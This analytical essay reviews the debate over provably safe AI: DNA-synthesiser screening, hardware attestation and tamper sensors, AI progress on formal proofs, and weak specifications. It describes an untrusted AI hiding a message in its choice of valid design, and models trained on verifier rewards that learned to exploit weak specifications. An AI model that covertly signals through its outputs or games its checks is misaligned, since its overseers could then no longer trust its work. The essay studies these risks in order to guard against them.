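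By contrast, suppliers that screened their orders in 2025 and 2026 mainly compared them with databases of known hazards and looked more closely at the matches. This usually lets new research through, but it may also let through new hazards. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them, and that software updates fixed most of the problem. An approved list would not have this weakness, because a redesigned protein would not be on it.

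Researchers have also applied formal methods to screening. The SecureDNA screening system uses cryptography to keep both the customer's order and the list of hazards secret. In 2025, Alan Sherman and colleagues formally analysed its communication protocols and found that one of them confirmed the identity of only one of the two parties. The developers have since fixed this. The analysis was useful, but it didn't examine whether the list contains the right hazards.

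### Viruses that cannot enter a cell

Ammann defends a much narrower claim about biology. She agrees that no feasible simulation could predict exactly how often an infected person will cough. But she thinks showing that a virus cannot enter human cells is enough to guarantee that it will not infect people. Scientists would model whether each viral protein could interact with each protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. For example, a virus with 10 proteins and a list of 3,000 human surface proteins would require 30,000 models.

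This is a sound overapproximation if the models are right. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a test that rejects every virus that can enter will also reject every virus that can infect. But the models would have to include every way a virus can enter. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so modelling surface proteins alone is not enough. Surface proteins also vary from person to person. Each model would also need a proved limit on its error, which Ammann doesn't provide.

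Ammann's test covers only one kind of harm. A toxin can poison someone without any virus entering a cell, and a virus of crops or livestock can do great damage without infecting anybody. Dickson had also mentioned DNA that someone inserts directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The specification in Example 4.7 of the paper Ammann co-wrote includes toxic chemicals, so a synthesiser could pass her test and still fail that specification. She offered the test only as a way to rule out infectious viruses. It is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a full simulation could do that, but it would not prove a synthesiser safe.

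Ammann admits that her test would also reject some gene therapies, since many use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. She therefore sketches a larger plan. Software would flag every sequence whose protein might help something enter a cell, and scientists would look for an antibody that neutralises each protein. Synthesisers would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody could be found. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would search genetic material from the environment for the flagged sequences.

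She says this is beyond current capabilities in several ways. It would block less medicine than the simple test, but safety would then depend on detecting an outbreak early and getting the right antibody to patients in time. A proof about the sequence could not show that either would happen.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even if engineers have proved that a synthesiser checks every signature, the buyer still has to find out whether the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof covers. Dickson therefore says, in his fifth limitation, that continuous inspection is needed. The real wiring might differ from the design, or somebody might have added a secret backdoor. A full check would mean studying the design documents and taking the machine apart, and the access that inspectors need could itself create security risks. He sees no way at all to check a chatbot on the internet.

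Dickson is responding to Dalrymple and colleagues, who claim that proof certificates could help rivals cooperate because anyone can check them with minimal trust. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries were willing to ratify partly because they could verify each other's compliance. But that verification has relied heavily on inspectors visiting the sites, so the comparison supports Dickson's critique.

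Tamper sensors could replace some of the inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a device erase its key when sensors detect tampering, and they suggest measuring things like temperature, pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. Erasing the key stops a synthesiser only if the machine cannot work without it, which is why Omohundro wants the check built into the core of the device. An attacker could also set off the sensors to put a laboratory out of action. According to the 2023 paper, proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack is an open problem. Even perfect sensors would reveal only tampering that happened after they were switched on, so they could not show that the factory had built the machine correctly.

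Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system. Typically, the manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip. The user sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with a hash, a short string computed from the software it is running. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old response. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the one in the proof, the user can be confident that the chip is running the verified software, provided the chip itself can be trusted. This also works over the internet, so Dickson was too pessimistic about chatbots.

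Pumps, valves and wires don't have such a fingerprint. The user has to trust that the manufacturer put the key in a machine that matches the proved design. Ammann mentions flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to put AI chips in a tamper-resistant casing with a secure processor that can check and enforce agreed rules. A version for synthesisers would have to control the chemistry as well as the computing. Ammann acknowledges that users also need to know that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and adds that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could reduce the secret information the parties have to share. These proofs can keep a company's order records private from an inspector, but they can't show whether the machine has an extra wire.

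Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack, demonstrated by researchers, in which someone hides a tiny extra capacitor in a chip. Each time a rare instruction runs, the capacitor charges a little, and when the charge is high enough it opens a backdoor. The software's fingerprint would not change. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure factories and reliable records of where each part has been, but they also want engineers to design hardware so that inspectors can find dangerous flaws with provably high confidence. They had therefore accepted much of Dickson's fifth limitation a year before he wrote it.

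Their disagreement is about how much inspection is necessary. With good tamper sensors, a thorough inspection at the factory might replace continuous inspection afterwards. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of machines. If a dishonest manufacturer has put a backdoor in 1% of them and inspectors examine 300, the chance of missing every bad one is about 0.99^300, or 5%. But if an attacker has altered just one machine out of 10,000, the same sample will miss it 97% of the time, and one machine could be enough for a terrorist.

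Laboratories also already own synthesisers without signature checks, and none of these measures would affect them. Omohundro expects a difficult transition in which older equipment remains vulnerable, and he thinks society will probably not replace most of its insecure infrastructure until after a major attack.

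## Can AI supply the missing models and proofs in time?

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs. His fourth limitation concerns the earlier steps of building a model and writing a specification. In 2024, he saw no sign that AI would soon make a big difference to those steps, and he concludes that major help will come only with superintelligence, if at all. That would be too late, because terrorists could use AI to design a virus before superintelligence exists.

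Dickson quotes Tegmark and Omohundro as conceding the point, but in that passage they worry that an AI may have to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code. This is a much harder task than the one Dickson is discussing. An AI could help an engineer model a water pump without being able to turn everything it knows into code.

### From one expert to a million

Dickson argues that an AGI would be only about as good as a human expert. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, and their models are still far from what a proof would need. He therefore doubts that adding even several orders of magnitude more experts would transform the field.

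This doesn't follow. If the total so far is 10 million hours, a million copies of an AGI working around the clock at human speed would match it in ten hours. In a year they would do about 8.8 billion hours of work, 876 times the total so far. The past failures show that the problem needs more than 10 million hours, but they don't show that 8.8 billion would be too few.

Dickson could have made a better argument from the work that AI cannot hurry. Imagine that researchers building a biological model spend 80% of their time thinking and programming, and 20% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

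1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s).

This is always less than 5, however large s is, so a 30-year project would still take more than six years. The limit matters for infection studies and brain scans, but much less for bridge design rules, because engineers have already done most of the measuring.

Dickson also assumes that AI will go from matching experts to surpassing them at everything. He leaves out systems that are far better than people at one kind of work and worse at others, which is what has happened with theorem proving.

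### Checking the work of an untrusted AI

Omohundro's reply relies on autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal text into formal statements. He expects AI to translate textbooks, engineering manuals and design documents into languages such as Lean. An untrusted AI in an untrusted data centre could then design a component and prove that it meets its specification, and people would only have to run the proof checker.

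He also gives a reason to think the proofs will be practical to write. He estimates that in current systems a formal proof is between 4 and 10 times as long as the informal argument behind it, a ratio called the de Bruijn factor. A competent programmer already has an argument for why a program works, so formalizing it should take only a few times more effort. This is persuasive for software, but it doesn't apply to proving that a new virus is harmless, because nobody has even an informal argument for that.

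Even when an untrusted AI supplies a valid proof, it has some choice in what it sends. If 1,023 designs meet the specification and the AI may also decline to answer, it has 1,024 options and can hide a ten-bit message in its choice. Ammann would therefore demand a proof that the solution is the only correct one, which reduces the message to one bit, whether the AI answers or declines. Most engineering problems have many solutions, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

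### How good the provers have become

Chip design is an example of what automated proof could do before these advances. A commenter on Dickson's post explained that chip engineers formally verify small parts and test the whole design with random inputs. A 2023 paper reported that proving one double-precision division unit correct took 7.5 hours of computing. The commenter doubted that AI would help prove advanced AI systems correct before superintelligence.

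The 7.5 hours are not a serious obstacle, since engineers need to run each proof only once and can run many in parallel. The number of possible states is a bigger problem. A circuit with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Omohundro replied that most chip-verification tools rely on search, and that AI would also be able to use general mathematical arguments. The induction proof for binary addition is one such argument.

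In August 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), a summary of his discussions with Ben Goldhaber, gives the same forecast, which turned out to be too cautious. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking the proof by computer took little time, although nobody could read 17 million lines in a day.

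Proofs about software have improved quickly too. In a talk in November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI could write verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collected 12,504 formal specifications. The paper tested nine AI models, which had to write both a program and its proof from a given specification. When the checker rejected an answer, the model saw the error messages and could try again, usually up to a total of five attempts. Tegmark's percentages count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

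| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of verifying existing programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% again combined the results of several models, whereas the 68% came from one. The best single model had reached 89%, still a large improvement.

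By May 2026 these numbers were out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a thesis supervised by Tegmark, reported that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. This result is not directly comparable with the 27%, because the tasks were a selection and the model could search a library of mathematics and had up to 50 calls per task. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported that an Amazon system built on Anthropic's Fable 5 had proved 669 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set based on a university mathematics competition. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) found that AI agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 selected tasks from another test, which uses proofs from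 existing Lean projects.

Larger programs are harder to write and verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents on writing and verifying 43 whole code repositories, some with more than 100 specifications. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, finished 27 of them in the 90 minutes allowed for each. It met 87% of the individual specifications, but the ones it missed often depended on general facts about the whole repository that it had failed to find. *Vero* did not test Fable 5, so current systems may well do better.

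### Who writes the specification?

The vericoding tasks and Vero's repositories came with specifications. One vericoding task is binary addition, the same problem as in Tegmark's toy example. Its specification requires the program to return a valid string of bits whose value is the sum of the two inputs. Without the requirement about the sum, a program that always returned 0 would have passed with a valid proof.

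Mistakes like this are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak. Another 15% were poor translations that the team had made from other languages using AI.

Such gaps become more dangerous when a system has an incentive to find them, as the hostile bridge designer would. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding them for Dafny programs that passed the verifier. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. Tan then removed the faulty tasks and trained again with several attempts per task, and the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

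The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to specify than safety, because mathematicians agree on what it means and can state it in a few lines. But even in mathematics, stating a problem formally can take a long time. Tan mentions that a team of experts formalizing a recent result by the mathematician Peter Scholze spent a month translating just the statement of the key theorem into Lean.

AI has begun to help with this part of the work too. Ganguly and colleagues had one AI agent write programs for competition problems and another write specifications for them, 11,533 in all. Their prover proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. A proof shows that the program has the property the agent wrote down, but not that this is the property a user needs. The original programs were in Rust and the proofs were about automatic translations into Lean. So even for software, the researchers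 needed tests to connect the proofs to the programs people would run, and they ran both versions on the same inputs to check that they behaved alike.

Experts had reviewed every specification in Vero. Ye and colleagues then let AI agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it, which exposed several errors the reviewers had missed. This is a clear case of AI helping with specification before superintelligence, contrary to Dickson's forecast. But the method can't detect a specification that is consistent but incomplete, such as one for addition that doesn't require the output to be the sum of the inputs.

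### Models that people can still audit

Programs are easy to model because their source code describes them completely. For physical systems, Ammann proposes AI assistants that would work much like coding assistants. An expert would describe part of a power grid, for example, and the assistant would draft the equations, suggest changes and look for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. Other systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses to include in the model.

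She doesn't want AI to do all of the modelling, since an AI could build its mistakes or bad intentions into the model. She wants people to be able to audit all of it. That is sensible, but it limits how much time AI can save. If an assistant drafts a model with 100,000 statements and an expert needs five minutes to check each one, the audit takes about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Fifty experts could finish in a month, if that many people understand the subject well enough.

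The evidence that AI can write such models is much weaker than the evidence about proofs. Ammann cites WorldCoder, a system that explores small simulated worlds and writes programs describing how they work. Omohundro cites a group that is formalizing chemical physics in Lean. Both are useful beginnings, but neither produces a model of a cell or a city street with a proved limit on its error. Dickson's forecast has held up better for models than for proofs.

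### What has anyone built?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test software on random inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do for AI safety. He considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large to verify.

Omohundro's example of interval arithmetic shows one reason for this. The method puts bounds on a calculation by tracking the smallest and largest value of each part. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest version puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Over the billions of operations in a large network, errors like this can add up until the bounds are useless. Better methods track how the parts are related, but Omohundro agreed that verifying such networks may not be fruitful.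 He would leave the network unconstrained and verify the programs or plans it produces. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore doesn't apply to the main proposals.

Dickson raised two other objections. He argued that a world model still leaves somebody to show that it matches reality, and he would rather study the threats directly. He also welcomed AI-written verified software but denied that it could replace work on the safety of general AI. He expects companies to keep using machine learning because it will outperform explicit programs at what it does best. And a tool that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as somebody asks it what to do next and connects the answers to a robot. Omohundro accepts that this is easy to do, so he wants hardware that blocks any action not proved safe, though such hardware would have to be almost everywhere to work.

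In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver, and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and its supporters had planned to do conceptual work first, then use better AI when it became available. This defence was reasonable in early 2025 but is weaker at the end of 2026, because better AI is now available.

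The commenter also pointed to projects funded by ARIA, a British government research agency. Its Safeguarded AI programme follows a plan by Dalrymple. According to Ammann, part of the programme funds the development of a language for models that combine known probabilities with uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability to. The language would make sound models easier to write and audit, though experts would still have to supply the models' content.

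*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* suggests designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds also bet $10,000 against $1,000 that this would not succeed. He wins if nobody has produced a formally verified design and made at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If somebody has, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, with advance access to the design. He loses if credible attempts fail. At these stakes, his opponent breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, about 9%. The opponent later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the first six months.

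If nobody tries to build the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet without any evidence that such a lock is impossible. But the discussion of the terms showed that it was hard to agree on a specification even for a lock, which is far simpler than a DNA synthesiser. One participant asked whether a custom device that defeated the lock in some unexpected way would count as picking it. Another suggested an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. A third said that defining "pick a lock" was a large part of the challenge.

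The most advanced practical work is on software. Tegmark said in 2025 that his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal. Tan built a test for AI from a related effort to verify a cryptographic library that Signal uses. In May 2026, Tan reported that AI's early results on the test were weak.

Even when the proofs are ready, people have to adopt them. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's ideas, one commenter thought that securing the world's infrastructure would take a Manhattan Project-scale effort lasting five to ten years, even with powerful AI, because people would have to change how they program and replace physical equipment. Omohundro agreed that the human response was the biggest uncertainty, and suspected that big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters. In his and Goldhaber's most hopeful scenario, AI would rewrite the world's software from 2025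 onwards, and vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". In May 2026, Tan wrote that formal verification still protected only a narrow set of critical components, such as compilers and cryptography, and that the software around them shipped without it.
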